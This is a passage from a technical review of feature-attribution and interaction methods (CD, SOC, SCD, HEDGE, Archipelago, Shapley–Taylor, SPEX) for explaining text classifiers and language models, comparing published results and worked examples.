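Suppose four sampled contexts contribute 0, 0, 0 and −2 to the input gate in "not good". "Good" contributes 1, so its share is the average of 0.231, 0.231, 0.231 and 0.150, which is 0.211. With CD's other rules unchanged, "good" has a phrase part of (0.5 + 0.211) × 0.762 = 0.541, whichever word comes before it. The interaction score is 0.205 − 0.541 = −0.336. This is between CD's value and the value when "not" has no influence.

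SCD also differs from CD in that it always adds the phrase to some context, whereas CD averages the phrase's effect with and without the context. If SCD scores better than CD, the sampling may therefore not be the only cause. The published formula covers only activation functions, so a program that kept the original sentence's output gate would still let the context rescale every score.

Applying contextual decomposition to transformers also requires deciding how to handle softmax and layer normalisation, which divide by a quantity that depends on many inputs at once. Jin and colleagues got better results when they did not decompose this divisor for short phrases, assuming that a short phrase hardly changes it.

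### Correlations on three datasets

Jin and colleagues tested both algorithms on SST, Yelp and TACRED, a relation extraction dataset in which a classifier labels how two entities in a sentence are related, for instance as siblings. For each dataset they trained a one-layer LSTM and fine-tuned BERT. The LSTM reached 82% accuracy on SST and 95% on Yelp, while BERT reached 92% and 96%. On TACRED, the LSTM's F1 score was 0.64 and BERT's was 0.68.

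Word correlation repeats the 2018 comparison of word scores with the coefficients of a linear model. Phrase correlation compares phrase scores with the human ratings in SST, which the classifiers did not see during training. Both sampling algorithms used 20 samples and up to 10 words of context on each side.

The comparison includes three methods that the earlier tests didn't. Direct feed gives the classifier the phrase alone and takes its output as the score. GradSHAP, an additive attribution method, estimates Shapley values from gradients. The corpus average applies the context-independent formula to sentences from the training texts, without a language model.

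| Method | BERT, words (SST) | BERT, phrases (SST) | LSTM, words (SST) | LSTM, phrases (SST) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Direct feed | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| GradSHAP | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| CD | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| ACD | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Corpus average | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| SCD | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| SOC | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

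Yelp and TACRED have no phrase ratings, so only word correlations are available:

| Method | BERT, Yelp | LSTM, Yelp | BERT, TACRED | LSTM, TACRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Direct feed | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| GradSHAP | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| CD | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| ACD | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Corpus average | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
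| SCD | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| SOC | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

SOC and SCD beat CD and ACD in every column. The gap is large for BERT, where CD's word scores on TACRED had almost no correlation with the linear model. For LSTMs, which CD was designed for, their lead over CD is at most 0.10, and only 0.02 to 0.03 on Yelp.

ACD scores far below CD on all three LSTMs here, which is surprising because Singh and colleagues had found that their new rules made little difference on an SST model. The two groups may have applied the rules differently, since the ACD paper is vague about how they work in an LSTM.

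These measures favour context-independent scores, because neither the coefficients nor the SST ratings depend on the rest of the review. The corpus average, which is roughly what such a coefficient estimates, has the highest word correlation in four of the six comparisons. A good result therefore shows that an algorithm has removed the context, as intended, but is weaker evidence that it describes what the network did with a particular sentence.

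In a second analysis, Jin and colleagues averaged each word's or phrase's scores over all its occurrences in the SST test set before computing the correlation. If CD's scores were sound on average and the context only made them noisy, averaging should bring CD up to the level of the sampling algorithms. In the LSTM, CD's correlation for words rose from 0.62 to 0.70 and SOC's from 0.72 to 0.74, narrowing the gap from 0.10 to 0.04, but the gap for phrases hardly changed. In BERT, CD's word correlation rose only to 0.36, compared with 0.63 for SOC, so something other than noise from the context must be wrong with CD's scores there.

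The phrase correlations are also weak evidence of how well a method captures interactions. On BERT, GradSHAP and SCD both have a correlation of 0.60, although GradSHAP only adds up word scores and so sets every interaction to zero.

### More context and more samples

Jin and colleagues varied the size of the context region, $N$, and the number of samples, $K$, on SST and plotted the correlations. More samples generally helped. A larger context region helped at first and then made no further difference. Sampling the context worked better than filling it with padding.

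They take the levelling off as confirmation that words and phrases usually don't interact with distant words. They also mention a less favourable explanation, that the language model has become the bottleneck. The curves are consistent with both explanations, and a correlation with out-of-context ratings would be a poor way to detect the occasional "but" that changes the meaning of something fifteen words earlier.

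In one negative SST review with a clause after "but", only SOC and SCD, not CD or GradSHAP, produced a heat map of BERT's prediction that reflected the change in sentiment. This is one example, but it is the kind of sentence for which people want phrase scores.

### What people preferred

Jin and colleagues used the trust-ranking task from the ACD paper for their human evaluation. On SST, people ranked explanations of BERT's predictions produced by SOC, SCD, ACD and GradSHAP. SOC ranked first, significantly ahead of ACD (p < 0.05) and GradSHAP (p < 0.001). On TACRED, people ranked explanations of an LSTM's predictions produced by SOC, SCD, CD and direct feed. SCD ranked first, ahead of CD and direct feed (p < 10⁻⁶ for both).

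The SST comparison is better controlled than the one in the ACD paper because all the explanations used the same parse tree. Raters couldn't prefer a method for its layout, so the difference must come from the scores. However, the paper reporting it doesn't give the number of raters, and trust still measures only how plausible an explanation seems.

Context-independent scores are better suited to finding phrases that a model treats as evidence wherever they occur. Jin and colleagues grew phrases with ACD's procedure, replaced the CD scores with their own, and kept the phrases that scored above a threshold. From the TACRED models they extracted patterns such as "a sister" followed by a person's name, which indicates siblings, and "chief engineer of the" followed by an organisation, which indicates one of its leading members. Such patterns should not depend on one sentence, so averaging over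 contexts is appropriate.

### The price of sampling

CD scores a phrase in one pass. SOC with 20 samples needs 40 runs of the classifier per phrase, plus the work of sampling the contexts. An ACD tree for a 20-word sentence takes at most 98 phrase scores, so building it with SOC would take up to 3,920 runs, compared with 98 for CD. Each sampled context fits only one phrase, so the program has to draw new ones for every candidate. SCD needs about half as many runs as SOC, but it must also store the recorded inputs and evaluate every activation function many times. Jin and colleagues report no running times, but they describe their choice of $N$ and $K$ as a trade-off between efficiency and performance.

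Later work on trees confirms that sampling takes the most computation. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (2022) proposes a method that can also group non-adjacent words, and acknowledges that this method takes more computation than CD or leave-one-out, which need no samples. *PE* (2024), which aims to build trees quickly, states that the computation needed for the scores in Chen and colleagues' method is proportional to the number of words times the number of samples.

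Sampling also makes SOC's scores random, whereas CD gives the same score on every run. In the "interesting" example, where one context in ten contains "not", a score based on 20 samples has a standard error of about 0.23 around its mean of 1.65. Running SOC twice on the same sentence could easily give 1.4 and 1.9. An interaction score combines up to three such estimates.

The language model also systematically affects the scores. If it put "not" before "interesting" in 30% of samples instead of 10%, the score would fall from 1.65 to 0.95, even though the classifier hadn't changed. SOC and SCD scores therefore depend on both the classifier and the language model. Jin and colleagues used a small LSTM that predicts words in both directions, trained on the same texts as the classifier. They mention that sampling from a masked language model such as BERT would be more precise but require more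 computation.

SOC's masked sentences are another weakness. Even if the sampled context reads naturally, replacing the phrase with padding makes the sentence unnatural, especially if the phrase is long. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2020) argues that occlusion methods often produce invalid or ungrammatical text, and instead samples likely replacements for the removed words from a language model. Unlike SOC, it keeps the real context and varies the phrase, so its scores still depend on the context. Jin and colleagues considered sampling both the phrase and its context, but found no evidence that this improved SOC.

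Direct feed avoids sampling, and on the LSTMs for sentiment it did about as well as SOC and SCD. To show why it is still risky, Jin and colleagues trained an LSTM on the normal sentences plus isolated words with reversed labels. The network remained as accurate on full sentences but learned to misclassify isolated words. Direct feed's word correlation fell to −0.38 and its phrase correlation to 0.09. SOC and SCD stayed above 0.60 for words and 0.55 for phrases, because they never give the classifier a word without a sentence around it.

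### Later tests

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, tested SOC and SCD against a simpler remedy. Their ArchAttribute method keeps the chosen words and replaces all the others with a neutral token, an underscore:

$$\phi(A) = f(A \text{ with neutral context}) - f(\text{all neutral})$$

This needs one run per phrase plus one for the neutral sentence, and the words in $A$ don't have to be adjacent. On BERT and SST, the correlations were:

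| Method | Words | Phrases |
|---|---|---|
| ArchAttribute | 0.809 | 0.836 |
| SOC | 0.768 | 0.794 |
| SCD | 0.709 | 0.742 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.568 | 0.737 |

The figures are higher than those of Jin and colleagues because they cover only the highest and lowest 10% of each method's scores, though Tsang and colleagues report similar results for other cutoffs. They support the earlier finding that SOC does better than SCD on BERT. But they conflict with Jin and colleagues' finding that sampling the context works better than padding it, since a neutral context is nearly the same as padding. The choice of token may explain the difference. An underscore can occur in ordinary text, so BERT may handle it better than padding. ArchAttribute is also Tsang and colleagues' own method, and the reversed-label experiment suggests a risk for it too, because a row of underscores with one word in it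 is unlike a normal sentence. ArchAttribute is still used for comparison, for example in *H-Sets* (2026), which looks for groups of interacting features in images.

Tsang and colleagues also criticise CD, SCD and SOC for lacking completeness, meaning that the scores of separate groups need not add up to the model's output. This matters for dividing a prediction among its phrases, but less in a tree, where the top row contains the whole sentence. SOC has no context to sample for the whole sentence, so its score is exactly the output for the sentence minus the output for padding.

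Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection*, applied SOC to BERT models that detect misogynous tweets in English and Italian. They recommend SOC and SHAP over gradients, integrated gradients and attention, based on a few worked examples in which they judged plausibility by their own expectations. The English model wrongly labelled "You are a smart woman" as misogynous. SOC gave "woman" by far the highest score, and deleting the word lowered the predicted probability by 0.48.

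Another of their examples shows what a context-independent score can leave out. The model also mislabelled "Ann is in the kitchen". Deleting "Ann" lowered the probability by 0.40 and deleting "kitchen" lowered it by 0.24, but SOC gave "Ann" 0.28 and "kitchen" only 0.07. SHAP scored "kitchen" as highly as "Ann". Attanasio and colleagues count SOC's explanation as faithful, and it does pick out the most important word, but a reader relying on it would probably miss how much "kitchen" mattered in this sentence.

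## How well these scores measure interactions between phrases

Sampling makes a phrase's score depend less on the words around it. But even if every phrase score were perfect, the interaction score for two longer phrases would not show which individual effects produced it. The score measures a single effect when each phrase is one word, but for longer phrases it adds up every effect that involves words from both, and different sets of effects can have the same total.

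### Two models with the same interaction score

In the ACD example "not very good", the scores were −0.2 for "not", 0.1 for "very", 0.8 for "good", −0.1 for "not very", 1.3 for "very good" and −0.9 for the whole phrase. The interaction score between "not" and "very good" was −2.0. ACD grows phrases from adjacent words, so it never scores "not" and "good" without "very". Suppose two models agree on all six scores but differ on that pair:

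| | Pairwise model | Set-phrase model |
|---|---|---|
| Score of "not" and "good" together | −1.4 | 0.6 |
| Effect of "not" with "very" | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of "not" with "good" | −2.0 | 0 |
| Effect that needs all three words | 0 | −2.0 |
| **Interaction score of "not" and "very good"** | **−2.0** | **−2.0** |

The interaction effect of a pair is its score minus the scores of its two words. The three-word effect is the whole phrase's score minus the scores of its single words and the effects of its pairs.

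The pairwise model negates "good" whether or not "very" comes between "not" and "good". The set-phrase model has learned "not very good" as a fixed expression and would rate "not good" as mildly positive. ACD produces the same tree for both models, but CD could distinguish them with one more pass that puts only "not" and "good" in focus.

In general, if $m(S)$ is the effect that needs every word in the group $S$, then

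$$I(A, B) = \sum_{S} m(S)$$

where the sum runs over all groups with at least one word from $A$ and one from $B$. For two phrases of five words each, there are 961 such groups.

### Decompositional interdependence

*LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* applies CD to LSTM language models and turns the interaction score into a measure of how strongly two groups of words depend on each other. The measure is called decompositional interdependence (DI):

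$$DI^t(A, B) = \frac{\lVert h^t_{A \cup B} - (h^t_A + h^t_B) \rVert_2}{\lVert h^t_{A \cup B} \rVert_2}$$

Here $h^t_A$ is the phrase part of the hidden state when $A$ is in focus, and $t$ is the position of the last word in either group. The numerator is the length of the vector of interaction scores, one for each entry of the hidden state. An earlier version of the work, *Word Interdependence Exposes How LSTMs Compose Representations* (Saphra and Lopez, 2020), used the logits instead of the hidden state.

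In the one-unit "not good" example, the interaction score was −0.321 and the phrase part was 0.205, so DI is 0.321 / 0.205 = 1.57. DI has no sign, so a negation and an intensifier can have the same value. Dividing by the phrase part can also mislead, because DI can rise when the interaction weakens. When the candidate update had a bias of 0.3, the interaction score shrank to −0.240, but the phrase part shrank more, to 0.086, so DI rose to 2.8.

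The English experiments used a language model with one layer of 400 units, trained on Wikipedia text. Saphra and Lopez ran it on sentences with known parse trees and compared DI with syntactic distance, the number of grammatical links between two words. In "Socrates asked the student trick questions", "trick" is one link from "questions", two from "asked" and four from "the".

Words close together in a sentence have higher DI whatever their grammatical relation, so they compared only pairs the same number of words apart. They also separated word classes that readily accept new members, such as nouns, from those that rarely do, such as prepositions. Within these groups, average DI generally fell as syntactic distance rose, and the trend was clearer for words further apart in the sentence. They show this trend as curves, with at least 100 pairs behind each point, but give no correlation coefficient.

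### Learning "either … or"

Saphra and Lopez used their synthetic experiments to study how such dependence arises during training. They generated a million random symbols from a vocabulary of 1,000 and inserted a pattern 1,000 times, consisting of an opening symbol, a span of fixed length, and a closing symbol. The opening and closing symbols stand for "either" and "or".

In one training set, the spans were random and appeared only inside the rule. In the other, they came from a list of 100, and each appeared 10 times inside the rule and 1,000 times elsewhere, often enough for an LSTM with 200 units to memorise it. If the spans were eight symbols long, their appearances outside the rule would take up 800,000 symbols, so the familiarity of the spans is not the only difference between the two training sets.

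The network trained on familiar spans learned sooner to predict the closing symbol after those spans, but it never learned to predict it after new random ones. However, when CD had only the opening symbol in focus, the phrase part did predict the closing symbol after a new span, and it began to do so earlier in training than in the other network. DI between the opening symbol and the span was also much higher with familiar spans, and it rose during training. Saphra and Lopez conclude that LSTMs learn long-range rules by building on shorter sequences they already know.

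The rise in DI fits this account. The claim that the network learned the rule itself has weaker support, because it is based only on the phrase part. The network's actual output after new spans was wrong, so the context part must have cancelled whatever the opening symbol contributed.

### The network's interactions or CD's errors

DI treats any difference between $h_{A \cup B}$ and $h_A + h_B$ as dependence between the words, but some of that difference may come from errors in CD. In a footnote, *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* reports that the sum of CD's two parts differed from the full logits by less than 0.001% on average. This check can't detect whether CD divided credit wrongly between the parts. DI includes any such error, which is described as crucial in the footnote.

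The same work contains an example of what the check can miss. Both versions print the share of one of two inputs to a sigmoid as

$$L_\sigma(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\sigma(y_1) - \sigma(0)) + (\sigma(y_2 + y_1) - \sigma(y_1))\big]$$

The last term should be $\sigma(y_2)$. As printed, $\sigma(y_1)$ cancels, so both inputs get equal shares whatever their values. This is presumably a misprint, but a program that used the formula would still produce parts that add up to the logits.

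CD can also miss an interaction. In the counting network that Hao built by hand, each "a" adds 0.462 to the cell, and the output is the tanh of the total. One "a" gives 0.432 and two give 0.728, which is 0.136 less than twice the output for one, so the two letters interact. But in the string "aa", CD gives each letter 0.364 and the pair 0.728, so both the interaction score and DI are zero.

The cause is CD's averaging rule, which splits the output of a tanh into Shapley values that always add up to the total. If two phrases make up the whole input and the cell only adds their contributions, their shares of the final tanh must add up to the share of the combined phrase. CD can detect an interaction that comes from a gate's multiplication, as in "not good", but here it divides the tanh's flattening effect between the two phrases instead of counting it as an interaction.

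So DI reflects both the network's interactions and CD's errors. The finding about syntactic distance is more reliable than a single DI value, because CD's errors could produce it only if they varied with that distance. They might, since words with close grammatical links may affect the gates differently from other words. A better check is to measure interactions without CD and see whether the trend remains.

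### Removing words instead

Most other definitions start from the outputs of a model with some of its words removed. Let $F(T)$ be the output when only the words in $T$ are present. For two words or phrases $i$ and $j$, the marginal interaction that Jin and colleagues used can be written as a second difference:

$$\delta_{ij}(T) = F(T \cup \{i,j\}) - F(T \cup \{i\}) - F(T \cup \{j\}) + F(T)$$

The result depends on which other words are in $T$, and the definitions differ in how they choose them.

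These methods work on any classifier that gives sensible predictions for sentences with missing words. CD uses the unaltered sentence, but it needs access to every gate in the LSTM.

CD can also find different interactions in two networks that give the same output for every input, because its results depend on how each network computes that output. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) counts this against CD and SCD as a failure of implementation invariance, one of six axioms in a table. CD and SCD satisfy none of the six, and SOC satisfies only implementation invariance. The dependence is a drawback for someone comparing two classifiers' behaviour, but not for Saphra and Lopez, who wanted to know how an LSTM composes its hidden state and couldn't have learned that from its outputs alone.

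### Splitting a sentence from the top

HEDGE, a method by Chen and colleagues, builds its trees in the opposite direction to ACD. It starts with the whole text, cuts it where the interaction between the two sides is weakest, then keeps cutting one piece at a time in the same way. For a text of $n$ words, only single words remain after $n - 1$ cuts.

To measure the interaction between neighbouring phrases $A$ and $B$, HEDGE averages the second difference over subsets of the phrases around them:

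$$\phi(A, B) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} \frac{|S|!\,(M - |S| - 2)!}{(M-1)!}\, \delta_{AB}(S)$$

This is the Shapley interaction index from game theory, restricted to a small neighbourhood. $N$ is the set of nearby phrases, $M$ is their number plus two, and $F$ is the probability of the predicted class, with padding in place of the missing words. Two nearby phrases give four subsets, and each subset takes four runs of the classifier, so one interaction takes 16 runs.

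In the "not very good" example, both models predict "negative". If we use the scores for that class in place of probabilities, the interaction is 2.0 for a cut after "not" and 1.6 for a cut after "very". HEDGE therefore separates "not very" from "good" in both models. Like ACD, it considers only unbroken phrases, so it can't distinguish the pairwise model from the set-phrase model.

The published rule also picks the lowest signed value of $\phi$, not the value closest to zero. In a review that the model classifies as positive, the phrase "not interesting" could have a strongly negative interaction for the predicted class. HEDGE would then rank this interaction as the weakest and split the phrase early. ACD's signed ranking has a similar problem.

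HEDGE scores a phrase by feeding it alone to the model and subtracting the highest output for any other class from the output for the predicted class. This method is similar to direct feed, which failed when Jin and colleagues trained an LSTM to misclassify isolated words.

### HEDGE against ACD

Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of tree on LSTMs. They took the highest-scoring phrase from each tree, moved its words to random positions in the sentence, and measured how much the probability of the predicted class fell. They repeated this 100 times per sentence and called the average the cohesion score.

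| Tree and network | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| ACD, LSTM | 0.015 | 0.038 |
| HEDGE, LSTM | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| HEDGE, convolutional network | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| HEDGE, BERT | 0.124 | 0.103 |

HEDGE did better on both datasets, but on SST the difference in probability was only half a percentage point. The test also favours long phrases, because moving more words disrupts a sentence more. Chen and colleagues note that both methods can select very long phrases, but limited phrase length only in their test with people.

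In that test, nine people saw the top feature, at most five words long, from each of 100 IMDB reviews and guessed the LSTM's prediction. They guessed correctly 89% of the time with HEDGE, 85% with LIME, and 68% with ACD. LIME scores only single words, so its result suggests that people could do the task nearly as well without information about interactions.

One example supports building the tree from the top down. Chen and colleagues also used their interaction measure to merge phrases from the bottom up. For the review excerpt "a waste of good performance", the bottom-up tree joined "waste" and "good" only at the last step, while the top-down tree contained "waste of good" as a phrase. They explain that the bottom of a tree has more pieces, so the interaction estimates there are less accurate, and early mistakes carry over into later merges.

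Another example compares HEDGE with ACD on a review that calls a film a "bravura exercise in emptiness". The LSTM wrongly classified the review as positive. HEDGE scored "bravura" as positive and "emptiness" as negative, and it showed the first half of the phrase turning the second half positive. ACD reversed the signs of both words. Chen and colleagues treat this as an error by ACD, although the way people read the two words doesn't show how this LSTM used them. ACD's negative score for "bravura" is still suspicious, because the LSTM's mistake is easier to explain if the word pushed its prediction toward positive.

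### Archipelago

Tsang and colleagues separate the question of which words interact from the question of what they contribute together. An interaction score combines the two. Suppose "bad" and "awful" each score −1 alone and −1.5 together. Their interaction score is +0.5, because the second word adds less than the first. Colouring the pair green for a positive interaction would confuse most readers. ArchAttribute, the scoring half of Tsang and colleagues' Archipelago method, gives the pair −1.5, which this report calls a phrase score rather than an interaction score.

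The other half, ArchDetect, finds the groups. For each pair of words it squares the second difference in two contexts, one with all the other words present and one with none, and takes the average:

$$\bar\omega_{ij} = \frac{1}{2}\Big[\Big(\frac{\delta_{ij}(\text{all others})}{h_i h_j}\Big)^2 + \Big(\frac{\delta_{ij}(\text{none})}{h_i h_j}\Big)^2\Big]$$

The numbers $h_i$ and $h_j$ measure how far each word is from its neutral replacement. ArchDetect then merges pairs that share a word, whether or not the words are adjacent. If "not" interacts with "good" and "good" with "very", all three form one group.

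Many of the required outputs can be reused for several pairs. A sentence of 20 words needs 422 runs, and one of 52 words needs 2,758. This saving depends on the assumption that real words do not interact in special ways with the neutral ones around them. That is plausible when the neutral word is an underscore, but it can fail, depending on the model.

Merging pairs into groups also loses information. A chain of weak pairs can join most of a sentence into one group, so the result depends on how many pairs count as interactions. The comparison in *H-Sets* fixes the number of groups at five.

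Tsang and colleagues argue that scores for separate groups should match the structure of the function. If a model computes $x_1 x_2 + x_3$, the first two inputs should together get $x_1 x_2$ and the third should get $x_3$. They call this condition Set Attribution and show that CD, SCD, SOC and several Shapley-based indices do not always satisfy it. ArchAttribute does when the groups don't overlap and each part of the function is zero at the neutral input. Like completeness, the condition matters less in a tree, where phrases overlap by design.

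Their comparison with SOC and SCD on SST tested phrase scores, so it is weak evidence about interactions.

### The Shapley–Taylor index

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, divide a model's whole output among single words and groups of words up to a chosen size $k$. With $k = 2$, each word gets the change it makes when added to an empty sentence. Each pair gets its second difference, averaged over all orders of arrival, with $T$ containing the words that came before both members of the pair. For a sentence of $n$ words, this gives

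$$I_{ij} = \frac{2}{n} \sum_{T} \frac{\delta_{ij}(T)}{\binom{n-1}{|T|}}$$

where $T$ runs over all subsets of the other words. The scores of words and pairs add up exactly to the difference between the output for the full sentence and the output for an empty one. The older Shapley interaction index, which HEDGE approximates, has no such guarantee, and Dhamdhere and colleagues show that it can exaggerate interactions or give them seemingly wrong signs.

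Unlike ACD and HEDGE, both Archipelago and the Shapley–Taylor index distinguish the two "not very good" models. The table leaves out Archipelago's division by $h_i h_j$:

| Pair | Archipelago, pairwise model | Archipelago, set-phrase model | Shapley–Taylor, pairwise model | Shapley–Taylor, set-phrase model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not", "good" | 4.00 | 2.00 | −2.00 | −0.67 |
| "not", "very" | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | −0.67 |
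| "very", "good" | 0.16 | 1.36 | 0.40 | −0.27 |

Archipelago's later merging step can still remove the difference. If all the nonzero values count as interactions, it puts the three words into one group with a score of −0.9 for both models.

The Shapley–Taylor scores for the set-phrase model are hard to interpret. "Very" strengthens "good" in this model, but the pair gets a negative score because the index divides the three-word effect of −2.0 equally among the three pairs. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that the scores for the largest groups the index considers also include all interactions among larger groups. With $k = 3$, the index would give "very" and "good" their own effect of 0.40 and assign the −2.0 to the three words together, but the explanation would be longer.

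The main obstacle is computation, because the formula requires running the model on every subset of the words. That is 16,384 runs for a 14-word sentence and over a million for a 20-word one. Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest either sampling some of the orders or first selecting a few important words and applying the formula only to those. The second shortcut could miss an idiom if its words matter only in combination and the selection method gives them low scores.

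### Tests where the interactions are known

The arithmetic tasks checked word scores against known answers and showed that plausible methods can fail. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, designed similar tests for interactions. They trained LSTMs with 20 hidden units to decide whether a string follows a rule, and kept only those that made no mistakes on the training or test data. Such a network must have learned the rule, so its strongest interactions should be between the symbols that the rule connects.

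The first rule requires only that a string's first two symbols be identical. The second requires every round or square bracket to have a matching partner in the right place, so "([])" is valid and "([)]" is not. The maximum length is 20 symbols.

To grade a method, Jumelet and Zuidema ranked each symbol's interactions with all the others and recorded where its true partner ranked. A grade of 1 means the true partner always came first, and random scores get about 0.5.

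The methods include integrated Hessians, which apply integrated gradients twice to measure how much one input contributes to another input's contribution. Group ablation removes two symbols together and records the change in output, so it measures the pair's total effect and not the surplus from combining them. The table shows how the grades depend on what replaces the missing symbols:

| Method | Identical symbols, zeros | Identical symbols, valid strings | Identical symbols, invalid strings | Brackets, zeros | Brackets, type swapped |
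|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.684 | 1.000 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.466 | 0.528 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.555 | 1.000 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.583 | 0.999 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.591 | 0.837 |

The choice of replacement matters at least as much as the choice of method. With zero vectors as replacements, no method scored perfectly on either task. With strings sampled from valid or invalid examples, the two Shapley indices found the identical symbols every time. The squared second derivative of the output with respect to two inputs, which needs no replacement, scored 0.93 on the identical symbols but only 0.413 on the brackets.

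Swapping round and square brackets works so well because changing the type of one bracket makes a valid string invalid, while changing both brackets of a matching pair keeps it valid. Suppose the network outputs 1 for a valid string and 0 for an invalid one. With all the other symbols unchanged, the second difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2 for a matching pair and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for any other pair, so the matching pair correctly ranks first.

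This calculation also shows that unrelated brackets have a second difference of 1, not 0. This doesn't lower a method's grade, which depends only on how the method ranks the pairs. A method can therefore get a perfect grade even if the sizes of its interactions are wrong, and those sizes matter in a tree of phrase scores.

Ordinary language has no obvious counterpart to swapping bracket types. A more general approach is to sample the missing symbols from strings that contain the remaining ones, much as SOC does with a language model. On the brackets, this gave grades of 0.989 for the Shapley interaction index and 0.991 for Shapley–Taylor. This is good evidence for sampling, but it doesn't test SOC itself, which still replaces the phrase with padding.

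Archipelago and integrated Hessians each got a perfect grade on the identical symbols with one kind of replacement, but neither did on the brackets with any replacement Jumelet and Zuidema tried. Their conclusion that both methods consistently fail to find the correct interactions is therefore too strong.

Jumelet and Zuidema left CD and ACD out of the comparison because, they say, these methods allow only contiguous groups to interact. This is true of ACD but not of CD, which Saphra and Lopez had already used to measure interactions between words several positions apart. Testing DI on the bracket task would show whether CD finds interactions that the network must have learned. The test would need no new theory, because CD's original equations cover a one-layer LSTM with 20 units.

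### From brackets to English

Good results on artificial strings did not carry over to English. Jumelet and Zuidema took a RoBERTa model trained to judge whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable and checked whether each word interacted most strongly with its parent in the parse tree. They limited sentences to 14 words so they could compute the Shapley indices exactly.

| Method | Zeros | Padding | Random words | Words sampled together |
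|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.702 | 0.757 | 0.518 | 0.491 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.746 | 0.668 | 0.714 | 0.696 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.741 | 0.708 | 0.704 | 0.658 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.577 | 0.516 | – | – |

Zero vectors gave some of the best results here, although they were among the worst replacements for the artificial strings. Group ablation, which doesn't isolate interactions, scored highest. Jumelet and Zuidema call the difficulty of generalising results from small tasks to large models the "Attribution Generalisation problem".

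They also suggest another explanation, that RoBERTa may rely less on grammatical links than they expected. The parse tree is only a guess about how the network works. Agreement with the tree had a rank correlation of only 0.14 with the model's judgement of acceptability.

Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, come closer to the check that DI needs. They measured interactions in GPT-2 and BERT by replacing words with padding:

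$$\frac{\lVert F(\text{all}) - F(\text{without } i) - F(\text{without } j) + F(\text{without both}) \rVert_2}{\lVert F(\text{all}) \rVert_2}$$

Here $F$ is the vector of probabilities the model assigns to each word in its vocabulary at one position. Singhvi and colleagues describe the measure as an approximation to the Shapley–Taylor index, but it uses only one of the contexts that index averages over, the one where all the other words are present. Like DI, the measure has no sign.

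The study used passages of up to 50 tokens and compared pairs of words matched on their distance from each other and on their distance from the word to be predicted. Wherever the rank correlation between interaction and syntactic distance was statistically significant, it was negative, as expected from the DI experiments. The correlations were stronger in BERT than in GPT-2.

This finding, obtained without CD, supports the idea that language models combine grammatically linked words more closely. But the models are transformers rather than LSTMs, and padding creates unnatural sentences. The agreement makes the DI result more believable but doesn't show that individual DI values are accurate.

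Idioms are another test, because the meaning of an expression like "break a leg" isn't the sum of its words' meanings. In BERT, words within idioms interacted more than the average pair of words at all distances. In GPT-2, they did so only when they were further apart and further from the word to be predicted. Singhvi and colleagues suggest that other influences are stronger at short range. Their measure covers only pairs, so it can't show whether a model treats a three-word idiom as a unit.

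### Longer inputs

Exact Shapley indices become impractical to compute at around 20 words, and most uses of large language models involve much longer inputs. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) extended the search for interactions to inputs of about 1,000 features. Bin Yu, who helped develop CD and ACD, co-wrote the paper.

SPEX masks many combinations of the input's features and records the model's output each time. It treats the output as a sum of contributions from groups of features and assumes that only a few groups matter. Techniques from signal processing and error-correcting codes identify those groups without trying every combination. To measure faithfulness, Kang and colleagues checked how well the contributions of those groups predict the model's output under other masks. On long inputs, SPEX was up to 20% more faithful than methods that score features one at a time.

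SPEX can require tens of thousands of runs of the model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold by training a set of decision trees to imitate the model on masked inputs and reading the interactions from the trees. It kept an advantage of about 20% over single-feature scores.

Both methods measure faithfulness on masked inputs, so masking itself may change how the model behaves even when the score is high. ProxySPEX also relies on an observation relevant to phrase trees, which is that in large language models, an interaction among many features usually comes with interactions among some of them. The set-phrase model, where "not" has no effect on "good" unless "very" is present, would be unusual under this pattern.
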